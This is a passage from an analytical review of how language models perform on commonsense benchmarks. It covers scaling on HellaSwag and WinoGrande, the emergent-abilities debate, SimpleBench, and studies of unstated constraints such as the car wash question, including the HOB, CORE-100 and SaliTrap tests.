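The forecast soon looked too pessimistic about scores. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, with a few examples in the prompt, got 95.3% on HellaSwag and 87.5% on WinoGrande. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, but on the straight line, a WinoGrande score of 87.5% would take roughly 170 trillion parameters, far more than any model had at the time. Something besides the number of parameters must have helped, which is consistent with the conclusion that size alone was not enough.

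These tests are now mostly of historical interest. Errors in the answer key also affect scores near the top of the scale. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new annotators disagreed with up to a quarter of the official answers in commonsense tests.

### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

HellaSwag scores climbed steadily as models grew, while WinoGrande scores stayed flat and then rose, a pattern closer to what is usually meant by emergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps can result from how researchers score the answers.

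Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability p¹⁰, which is about 3% when p is 0.7, 35% when p is 0.9, and 74% when p is 0.97. Judged by completed tasks, the model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding, even though its average number of correct steps rises steadily from 7 to 9 to 9.7.

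Schaeffer and colleagues derive the same effect from the smooth fall in prediction error. If a model's loss per token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c a positive constant and α a negative one, the probability of getting one token right is exp(−(N/c)^α). The probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly that number to the power L. Longer answers therefore give an accuracy curve that starts flatter and rises more sharply. They acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but the curves still resemble the published ones.

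Multiple-choice marking has a similar effect because a model gets credit only when it gives the right option the highest probability. If the right option's probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55 on a question with two options, the mark goes from zero to one. The Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

A small test can also make improvement look more sudden than it is. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.4 would finish the ten-step task about once in ten thousand attempts, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test with a few hundred questions. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic problems for the GPT-3 family and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the jump disappeared. They also found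 that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, depended on two scoring methods, multiple choice and exact match. They produced apparent emergence in image networks, too, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

Wei replied that exact answers are often what people want, and that not every jump disappears with a smoother measure. In one task, transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the loss had a sharp kink. In another, several measures that gave partial credit rose abruptly at the same model size. Wei also pointed out that nobody had yet shown how to use a smooth measure on small models to predict when a large one would start getting whole answers right. Some behaviours could not be predicted even from a model trained with half the computing power.

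The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a jump in scores doesn't necessarily mean anything new has appeared inside the model. They don't show that the improvement is unreal, and the difference between 3% and 74% matters a great deal to someone who needs all ten steps done. Calculating the success rate as p¹⁰ also assumes that mistakes can never be repaired. A model that noticed and fixed its errors would finish more often than that, which is one reason why stopping to reconsider matters so much in long tasks.

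Sheng Lu and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. They argue that seemingly new abilities come mostly from this one skill, combined with memory and a good command of language. They also argue that post-training on instructions lets a model use the skill without examples in the prompt.

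This fits the classic common-sense tests less well, though it may be right about many puzzle-like tasks. The Gopher models had no instruction training, and their scores rose with size even without examples in the prompt. Adding up to 64 examples improved the largest model's score by less than two points on HellaSwag and PIQA. The gain was 3.5 points on WinoGrande and about seven on Social IQa, perhaps because Social IQa's wording is less natural and examples show what sort of answer is expected.

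### When people disagree about the answers

All the scores so far rest on the assumption that each question has one answer that any sensible person would give. Nguyen and colleagues dropped this assumption. They took 4,407 short statements from sources that included news stories, campaign emails, books of aphorisms and collections made for AI research, and recruited 2,046 Americans online. Each person read 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. On average, 23 people judged each statement.

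The researchers put the same two questions to 35 models. A model's consensus score is how often its own opinion matches the majority's, and its awareness score is how often it correctly predicts the majority. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two:

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Twelve of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Claude 3 Opus disagreed, which lowered its consensus score, but it correctly predicted that most people would agree.

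The best model, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the people. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person. Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model of its time, beat only about a third of the people. Flan-T5-XXL, a much older and smaller open model, scored 80.4%, almost the same as GPT-4's 80.6%.

Within families of models, scores rose by an average of 8.6 points with each tenfold increase in size (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 13.4). This is good support for the weak form of the claim, because it comes from six families and a different kind of test. Exceptions included Meta's LLaMA-2 family, in which the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, outscored a third of the people, the one with 13 billion outscored almost nobody, and the one with 70 billion outscored 7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that differences in training data explain this.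 They also found no significant link between a model's common-sense score and its rating on LMArena, where users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one.

In a second analysis, the researchers treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree with a statement. They then compared the level of agreement within this population to the level among people, statement by statement. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60, so the human standard is itself fairly unsteady. The best models reached 0.43. Among OpenAI's models, the correlation fell from 0.33 for GPT-3.5 to 0.13 for GPT-4o. The researchers think post-training may be responsible, since it pushes models towards one highly rated answer and so hides the spread of human opinion.

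This scoring method has its own weaknesses. A person can doubt that 80% of success is showing up without lacking common sense, and almost all the models did better on statements that were plain facts or concerned the physical world. The method also favored people, because their own votes helped to form the majority. The study is most useful for correcting the idea that there is a single "human level". On a test with contested answers, a score of 95% may mean only that a model agrees with the people who wrote the answer key.

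### Easy questions with small changes

A model that has learned a compact account of how things work should still answer correctly when a question changes in ways that don't matter. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested this with a problem they call "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. That everyday fact isn't in the question, so the reader has to supply it.

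The researchers made four versions of the problem that differed only in the numbers, none above seven, and gave each one to each model at least 30 times. Most models were right less than 40% of the time, and several never were. GPT-4o had the highest average at 59%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 51% and GPT-4 at 48%. Accuracy also varied greatly between versions. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, although a person would hardly notice the difference between them.

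Control questions ruled out some obvious explanations. The models could work out how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1. They could evidently read the numbers, add them and identify Alice as a girl, but failed to combine these steps to work out how many sisters her brother has.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem. It solved all four versions almost perfectly, even when the researchers replaced Alice with Bob, but its accuracy collapsed on a new version that included both Alice and Bob and needed the same reasoning. The researchers suspect that the original problem was in Claude's training data. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose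 from near zero to near perfect on most versions, but it also failed on the version with both Alice and Bob. Leaked questions could therefore explain Claude's result, though the experiment doesn't establish that they did.

Most of the larger reasoning models beat ordinary models several times their size on a variant about male and female friends. The ordinary models averaged below 20% on this and two harder variants. Some reasoning models' scores still changed sharply when only the numbers in the problem changed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a test of advanced high-school mathematics, and 59% on the friends problem. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 94% and 0.3% on the same two tests. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much steadier and averaged above 70%, though nobody outside the company can check their training data.

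The models in this study are one to three years old, and the researchers admit that the problems they used are not very varied, so the result is a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do with family puzzles. It is better evidence about test scores, because it shows that a model could do very well on hard exams while its grasp of an easy problem depended on the numbers in it.

### Reasoning that is too logical

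Training models to reason at length does not improve every kind of everyday judgement. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues compared four reasoning models with three ordinary ones on 200 short inferences, asking each time whether one statement follows from another.

Formal logic and everyday usage sometimes agree, as in "If it rains, the ground is wet; it is raining; so the ground is wet", but they can also disagree. In standard logic, "You are obliged to tell the truth" implies "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie", which most people would find absurd. In the same logic, "You may have cake or fruit" does not imply "You may have cake", though even a child would infer it.

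The reasoning models were right every time when logic and usage agreed, and mostly followed logic when the two conflicted. Two pairs of models allow a closer comparison, because each pair has a reasoning model and an ordinary one built from the same base model. On steps that logic allows and people reject, the ordinary version of Qwen3 matched everyday judgement 67% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 2.5% for the reasoning version. For Olmo 3.1, the figures were 42.5% and 22.5%. The ordinary versions also matched everyday judgement more often on steps that people accept and logic forbids, but by a smaller margin. Size did not help either, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b accepted these steps 12% of the time, half as often as the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

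The models matched everyday judgement much more often when told to consider what people would naturally infer. With that instruction, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Olmo matched it in about three quarters of the disputed cases, and the two OpenAI models in about half. So these models had more everyday understanding than they used by default.

But whether one statement "follows" from another can reasonably be read as a question about logic, and on that reading the models' answers are correct. Ozeki and colleagues say that they were not testing common sense in general, and they have not yet checked their labels against the judgements of a large number of ordinary people. Their paired comparison is still valuable because it shows that post-training moved everyday judgement a long way in the unwanted direction while the size of the base model stayed the same.

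### Harder tests and the newest scores

As models came to score well on the old tests, researchers wrote new ones designed to make them fail. The best known is SimpleBench, by the maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained. Its 213 questions, each with six options, cover space, time, social cues and tricks of wording, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. One published example gives enough numbers for an averages problem about someone dropping ice cubes into a pan while an egg is frying, then asks how many whole cubes are left in the pan at the end. The answer is zero, because the ice melts. A model's score is its average over five attempts at every question.

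When SimpleBench appeared in 2024, leading models scored below 50% on it. Nine people who took part of the test averaged 83.7%, and according to SimpleBench, even smart high-school pupils could score above 90%. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was listed at 76.4%. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, according to Doroshenko, who follows such rankings in a newsletter. That was still 1.8 points below the average of the nine people.

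Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company, gives the benchmark's ranking on 8 September 2026, in which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra 83.6%. The top two had passed the human average, and scores had doubled in about two years on a test designed to expose a lack of common sense. Anyone who cited SimpleBench in 2024 as proof that language models could not manage everyday reasoning should count the new scores as evidence against that view.

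The models' lead over people is less certain than the rise in their scores. The human average comes from only 225 answers, 25 from each of nine participants. Chance alone could shift that average by about five points either way, even before allowing for differences between the participants, and the best model is only three points ahead. The standard prompt, quoted by Epoch AI, also describes the model as an expert at reasoning that always picks "the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint when a question's trap is a calculation about ice in a hot pan.

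Other recent tests have produced less encouraging results. *Com²* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the consequences of events. Models did well when one event led to another in the ordinary way, and Qwen2.5 scored 83% on these questions with either 7 or 32 billion parameters. When a sudden event broke the chain, every model, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini, scored between 24% and 34%. Across the main set of questions, Qwen2.5 scored no higher with 32 billion parameters than with 7 billion.

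This could be a real weakness, and coping with a sudden change of circumstances is part of common sense. But it is odd that models so different in size and training all score about the same, and the questions may be at fault. A language model wrote them, along with the chains of events that determine the right answers. Human checkers got 92%, but unlike the models, they could see diagrams of those chains.

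### What caused the rise

The Gopher models are the clearest case of size improving a common-sense score. They shared the same training text, nobody had trained them for the tests, and the answer choices on WinoGrande didn't hint at which was correct. A gain of about 20 points under these conditions is hard to explain except by size. It doesn't show whether the larger models had formed a compact understanding of everyday life or stored many more cases, since either would help with questions about pronouns and maps.

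Scores can also rise without a larger model. At the time of Hoffmann and colleagues' study, UNICORN held the record on all four tests. It had 11 billion parameters and had trained on six collections of commonsense questions. It beat Gopher, a model 25 times larger, by more than ten points on every test. An observer told only that UNICORN was new and scored higher might well have attributed the improvement to scale.

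Nobody outside the companies that built the models now leading SimpleBench can separate the effect of size from that of better data and post-training. SimpleBench kept its questions private so that models couldn't train on them, which makes simple leakage less likely, although the project has since published a set of them. Keeping questions private doesn't prevent developers from training models on trick questions in the same style. The increase from 41.7% to 86.6% is therefore strong evidence that models improved at this kind of question, but only weak evidence that greater size caused the improvement.

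Repeating the Gopher comparison with recent models would help, provided that the questions were new to all of them and did not list possible answers. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to recognise the right answer. The option "none" gives the model a clue that ice melts, which an ordinary request for help with breakfast would not.

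## Experiments with everyday constraints left unstated

On 15 February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

The question spread quickly and became the standard example of an unstated constraint, a condition that the question leaves out but that determines which action works. Answering it takes no specialist knowledge, and any of the four assistants could surely have explained that a car wash needs a car. The question therefore tests the middle form of the claim, that larger models will apply everyday knowledge without a reminder.

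### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Opper ran the first large test. The company sells access to many developers' models through one service and promotes its own tools for improving their answers. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that Opper asked 53 models the question with no other instructions, and that each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 models chose driving. Opper then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right every time, another 15 were right at least once, and 33 were never right.

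The wrong answers justified walking as a way to save fuel and help the environment. Some of the right answers rested on equally poor reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so a walk pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten later runs, it gave much the same reasoning but chose walking every time. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, even though the car was at home.

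These results show no obvious relationship to model size or release date. One of the five reliable models was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older, lightweight model, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times in ten. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times in ten, but the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. A single question is a poor basis for ranking models, though, and it can't distinguish a model that takes the car into account from one that tends to recommend driving anyway.

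Opper also had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements online, put the same question and the same two choices to 10,000 people. Of these, 71.5% said "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better.

### A riddle or a fair question?

Nearly three in ten people said "walk", probably in part because people are careless and in part because the question is odd. Rapidata's participants chose between two buttons and had little reason to think hard. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, doubted the human figure, complained that people don't normally talk in riddles, and objected that Opper had used models that don't "think" before answering. The last objection is only partly right, because Opper also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which was right twice in ten tries, and Sonar Reasoning Pro, which was never right.

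The complaint about riddles is stronger. Nobody would ask a friend the car wash question, since the answer is too obvious. A listener who assumes that the speaker has a real choice may therefore look for a reading in which walking makes sense, such as the car already being there. In *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most careful study of such questions so far, trained raters vetted every scenario for one of the tests. At least four of five raters had to agree on the better action, feel confident about it and find the wording natural enough. A version of the car wash question failed even after a rewrite, though Li and colleagues don't say which requirement it missed.

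However, ambiguity can't explain most of the wrong answers. A model that assumed the car was already at the car wash would presumably have said so instead of citing the fuel savings. Models also usually abandon the answer when someone points to the problem. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times and got no right answers. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself 19 times. The follow-up nearly gives the answer away, but the corrections show that the model had the relevant fact.

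Models also struggle with other questions built the same way. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 brainteasers of 20 kinds. One kind includes questions such as whether to walk or drive a rental car back to an agency across the street, or whether to walk or sail to a dock that repairs boats. The models averaged 40.0% on this kind, one of the two hardest, and GPT-4o got none right. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3% on the whole test, only three points more than it scored without extended thinking.

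BrainBench suggests that a model's generation matters more than its size. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini both scored 39.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, came within three points of Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking. The results for each type of question are rough because there are only five questions per type. Tang describes ten runs of each question, but the published percentages fit three runs much better. BrainBench has no human score for comparison.

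### What happens as the distance grows

Li and colleagues wanted to know how the nearness of the car wash and the need for a car combine to produce an answer. They used seven open models, whose exact probabilities researchers can read, and computed a score for each prompt at distance d:

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that walking is the model's more likely answer, and zero means even odds. A score of 2.2 corresponds to odds of about nine to one in favour of walking.

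They varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for the car wash and for a coffee shop. With the coffee shop, the score should start positive and fall, since people walk to a nearby café and drive to a distant one. With the car wash, distance should make no difference, because the car has to get there whether it is 10 metres away or 10 kilometres. If a model let that fact settle the matter, its score would be negative at every distance, and the curve would be flat. If it treated the fact as just one more consideration, the car wash curve would look like the coffee curve moved down by some amount δ:

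s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

All seven models showed the second pattern. The two curves had a correlation of between 0.80 and 0.97, and δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. In Qwen3-32B, for example, the preference switched from walking to driving at about 5 kilometres for coffee and about 2 kilometres for the car wash. The need for a car made the model favour driving at a shorter distance, as rain or a heavy bag might. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when the errand was filling the tank at a petrol station or replacing a flat tyre.

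GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that answered the car wash question correctly, had the same kind of curve. Its δ was −2.5, almost the same as the −2.4 of Qwen3.5-27B, which got the question wrong. But GPT-OSS-120B had only a weak preference for walking even for a coffee 10 metres away, scoring 0.9 against 6.1 for Qwen3.5-27B, so a small shift was enough to change its answer to driving. On the original question alone, it would have seemed to be the only model that took the car into account.

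| Model | Mean score for the car wash at 100 m | Right answers out of 18, three errands | Distance from which it prefers driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | 2 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 6 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | 1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 0 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 0 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 16 | 10 m |

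Performance did not improve steadily with size across the four Qwen3 models, although the largest has eight times as many parameters as the smallest. The largest was also the only one to get all 18 prompts wrong. This counts against the middle form of the claim, at least for models of this size, but it is not direct evidence about the much larger commercial models.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the curves. First, a flat line is a strict standard, since a sensible person might feel even surer about driving at 100 kilometres than at 100 metres. Whether the score stays negative should matter most. Second, the models had no chance to reason, because Li and colleagues put the word "Final" straight after the question and read off the probabilities of the two answers. Answers collected in other ways can differ a lot. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving on all six wordings of the car wash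 question in this test but chose it only once in ten tries in Opper's.

The constraint can also influence a model enough to produce the right choice. When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheap shop that didn't offer the service needed, five of six models chose correctly at every price. But the curves for shops with and without the service had similar shapes, so the constraint hadn't ruled the shop out, even though the models chose correctly. Such a model can be reliable until the price is low enough, or the distance short enough, to outweigh the constraint.

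### The kinds of constraint that models miss

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), and ran each prompt ten times on each of 14 models. Here the models answered in their own words, and another model graded them. An unstated constraint applies in 142 of the prompts. It may concern presence (the car has to be at the car wash), capability (nobody can carry a sofa home on foot), validity (a car with a flat tyre shouldn't be driven), scope (a petrol station may not repair tyres) or procedure (the shop is closed).

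The models did well on most of these, averaging 84.2%. They averaged 61.5% on presence constraints, compared with 82% to 93% on the other kinds, and 12 of the 14 models did worst on presence. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1% of the presence constraints right, GPT-5.4 got 60.6%, and Llama 4 Scout got 29.4%. So the car wash question is unusually hard and a poor guide to how often models miss unstated constraints in general.

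Li and colleagues don't explain why presence is so hard, but reporting bias may be part of the reason. People write that a sofa is heavy or a shop is closed because these things cause problems that others may not foresee. Hardly anyone writes that a car has to be at the car wash, while advice to walk short distances is common. Consistent with this, on 19 scenarios that Li and colleagues wrote with three strengths of misleading cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest, such as a car wash "literally 50 meters" from the door, to 84.3% with the weakest.

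Larger models did not reliably do better here either. On presence constraints, Qwen3-32B scored 54.4% and Qwen3-14B scored 42.8%, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 31.7%, ten points lower than GPT-OSS-20B.

### Taking the constraint away

All the scores so far give full credit to a model that always recommends driving. Asking whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card will identify such a model, because it will still recommend driving. A model whose answer depends on whether the car has to be there will recommend walking.

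HOB included prompts of this kind, but the versions with and without the constraint differed by ten words on average, so the wording could have affected the answers. Li and colleagues therefore built a stricter test, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a very small edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes an object that was too heavy to carry easy to carry. Raters had to agree that the edit changed which choice was better. Ten models then chose between two labelled options, seven times for each version.

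Call the action that the constraint requires C. Let pA be the probability that a model chooses C when the constraint is active, and pR the probability that it still chooses C after the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

A perfect model has pA = 1 and pR = 0, so S = 1. A model that always chooses C has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so S = 0, even though it would get full marks on an ordinary test. Li and colleagues also report selectivity as a balanced score, (1 + S)/2, on which guessing gives one half. This score is the average of the accuracies on the two versions.

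GPT-5.4 shows how much this matters. Its pA was 0.92 and its pR 0.31, so

S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and the balanced score is (1 + 0.61)/2 ≈ 0.81.

For the human raters, pA was 0.96 and pR was 0.10. Calculated from the unrounded figures, S was about 0.87 and the balanced score was 0.93. GPT-5.4 would score four points below people on an ordinary test, which includes only the questions with a constraint. When both versions of the questions are included, its selectivity is 26 points lower than theirs.

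| | pA | pR | S | Balanced score | pA on presence constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

The second error, applying a constraint that isn't there, turned out to be the more common one for all ten models. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually acted on one that didn't. An ordinary test would have ranked it first, and on the balanced score it came fourth. The reason such tests hide this error is simple arithmetic. The gap between pA and the balanced score is half the difference between the two error rates:

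pA − (1 + S)/2 = ½ [pR − (1 − pA)]

So an ordinary test flatters a model whenever it over-applies constraints more often than it misses them.

Treating the two errors as equally bad is debatable. Taking unnecessary trouble over a lamp is a much smaller mistake than trying to carry a couch, and a careful person who can't tell which situation they are in may well choose the safe option. But the prompt named the object, so the models had the information needed to distinguish the two situations. The middle form of the claim is about whether that word changes the decision. Selectivity measures this, but not how much harm a wrong decision would do.

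DeepSeek V4 Pro is a significant exception. Its selectivity of 0.876 slightly exceeded the raters' 0.867, but the difference is well within the margin of error (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.92), so the result is best read as a tie. If anything, the human figure is too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the scenarios and kept only those on which raters agreed. A language model can therefore do about as well as people at this task. The ten models tested date from July 2026 or earlier. They do not include Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which lead SimpleBench and may well also reach the human level.

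The original weakness persisted in weaker models. Averaged over all ten models, pA was 0.73 for presence constraints and at least 0.92 for every other kind. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 was right on 47% of presence items and on every item of the other four kinds. It also over-applied constraints in about three scenarios out of ten, so general caution evidently doesn't protect a model from the car wash mistake.

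Stating the constraint helped the models that had been missing it. A clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than an equally long clause about the couch's colour. The gain was 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B, 11 for Qwen3-32B and at most seven for the other models. The pattern fits the prediction that better models need fewer hints, though differences in training could explain it as well as differences in size.

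### Is the constraint represented inside the model?

A model might miss a constraint because its network doesn't register it, or because the network registers it without any effect on the answer. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tried to find out which happens in two open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside a network as input, to distinguish prompts in which a constraint applied from prompts in which it didn't. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

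Li, Krishnan and Padman then recorded each model's internal state on a prompt that stated the constraint, and copied it into a run on a prompt that left the constraint out. In Qwen3-14B this moved the score towards the right answer by 6.4, which multiplies the odds by about 600, and had little effect on prompts without a constraint. In GPT-OSS-20B it changed almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the information is present in both models but doesn't always affect the decision.

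That conclusion is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. The scenarios come from HOB, so the probe may have picked up differences in wording rather than the constraint. Copying in a state from a prompt that includes the constraint supplies the missing information, so it can't show that the model already had it. Jo's follow-up question about how the car would get washed is a cruder test, but it gives more direct evidence that a model can have the fact and fail to use it.

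### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Most models appear not to notice the problem in the car wash question. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to SaliTrap, a test of 1,145 items that each ask for a calculation or plan based on something impossible. One item gives the dimensions of a funnel, a worker's walking speed and the price per trip, and asks how many trips it will take to carry 300 kilograms of sand in the funnel, even though the sand would run out of the bottom. In another, a student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to improve a mark from the day before yesterday.

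A model avoids the trap if it points out the impossibility and doesn't then do the task. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this on 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 did so on 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had matched the human raters on CORE-100, avoided only 14.4% of the traps. Models also did worse on items with more numbers, as one would expect if numbers prompt them to calculate.

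These scores are a poor guide to how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the items were chosen or rewritten to be hard for strong models, which lowers the scores. Wu and colleagues used language models to write and rewrite the items, and tried them out on four strong models. They kept items on which a model failed and made the others harder. All four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were later among the 12 tested.

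In some answers, a model named the problem and then did the task anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this on 44.0% of all items, Kimi K2 on 42.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13.5%. Wu and colleagues highlight a much higher figure, that GLM-5.1 did the task 86.2% of the time after recognising the problem, but this leaves out the answers in which it recognised the problem and rightly declined. With those included, the published rates imply that GLM-5.1 did the task in about 56% of the answers in which it noticed a problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 17%. These rates are still high, though Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger model, was much more likely to act on what it had noticed.

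Some of this compliance may have been reasonable. In one item, a shopper wants to spend amusement-park tokens at a supermarket and asks how much to pay after a discount. A helpful cashier would say that the shop doesn't take tokens and that the bill comes to 250 yuan. Under the grading instructions, a long calculation after a warning counts as compliance, so a model that answered like the cashier could be marked as failing. It is harder to defend a model that notes that sand will fall out of a funnel and then plans how to carry sand in one.

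To test whether the models that had complied understood the problem, Wu and colleagues took the items that four models had flagged but carried out anyway, and asked about them again in three ways. A hint that the task might be impossible corrected between 60.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 98.8% (GLM-5.1) of these failures. Telling the model outright that the question was a trap corrected 90.4% to 98.9%. When the researchers removed the task and asked only whether the key statement was physically possible, the models were right 90.1% to 96.5% of the time.

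Wu and colleagues infer that models fail because the framing of the task suppresses knowledge they have. That seems right for the items they tested, but it is close to what one would expect, since the models had already mentioned the problem the first time. Items where a model carried out the task without any sign of noticing the problem would have been a better test, because the model might have lacked the knowledge. Wu and colleagues did not test those items, so the high recovery rates don't apply to all the failures.

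The evidence still adds to the car wash studies. A model can miss the decisive fact, or it can state the fact and continue with a plan that the fact rules out. The second failure bears more directly on the strong form of the claim, but SaliTrap measures it only in single answers, where no one has yet put work into the plan and nothing is lost by stopping.

### Whether better prompts help

If models have the knowledge but don't use it, the right instructions might be enough to bring it out. Jo got this idea from InterviewMate, Jo's own job interview coaching product, which had answered "drive" to the car wash question when ordinary chatbots answered "walk". To find out why, Jo added parts of InterviewMate's instructions to the question one at a time and ran each combination 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

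The model was still wrong every time when it was told that it was an expert adviser. Adding facts about the user, including that the car was parked in her driveway, produced six right answers. Adding a four-step framework instead, in which the model had to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result, produced 17. With both the facts and the framework, the model was right 19 times. Making the model state the goal therefore helped more than giving it the facts. With the framework alone, the task line was mainly about the car in all 17 right answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. Once the context includes "get your car to the car wash", "drive" is the natural continuation.

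The improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) repeated the test on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short framework prompt, the model was right in all 100 runs. When the same four steps were part of InterviewMate's full instructions of more than 60 lines, it was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be there. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for encouraging the model to answer before it reasons. In one informal trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, and then concluded that the car had to be driven.

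Both studies used one question and one family of models. The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 on the bare question, so it doesn't show how much the framework contributed to the perfect score. Even a prompt that works every time gives only limited support to the middle form of the claim, because someone has to realise that the request needs that prompt.

Wu and colleagues tested a general instruction on more than a thousand SaliTrap items. It told two models to check first whether the tools and conditions could do the job, and to stop if they couldn't. GLM-5.1's trap avoidance rose from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. Two other prompts produced gains of 18 to 22 points. The least effective prompt required an explicit verdict on whether the task was feasible before anything else. Under that prompt, GLM-5.1 almost never carried out a task without noticing the problem,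 but it still avoided only 43.8% of the traps. In most of the remaining answers, it must have mentioned the problem and gone ahead anyway, which suggests that a required check can become a formality.

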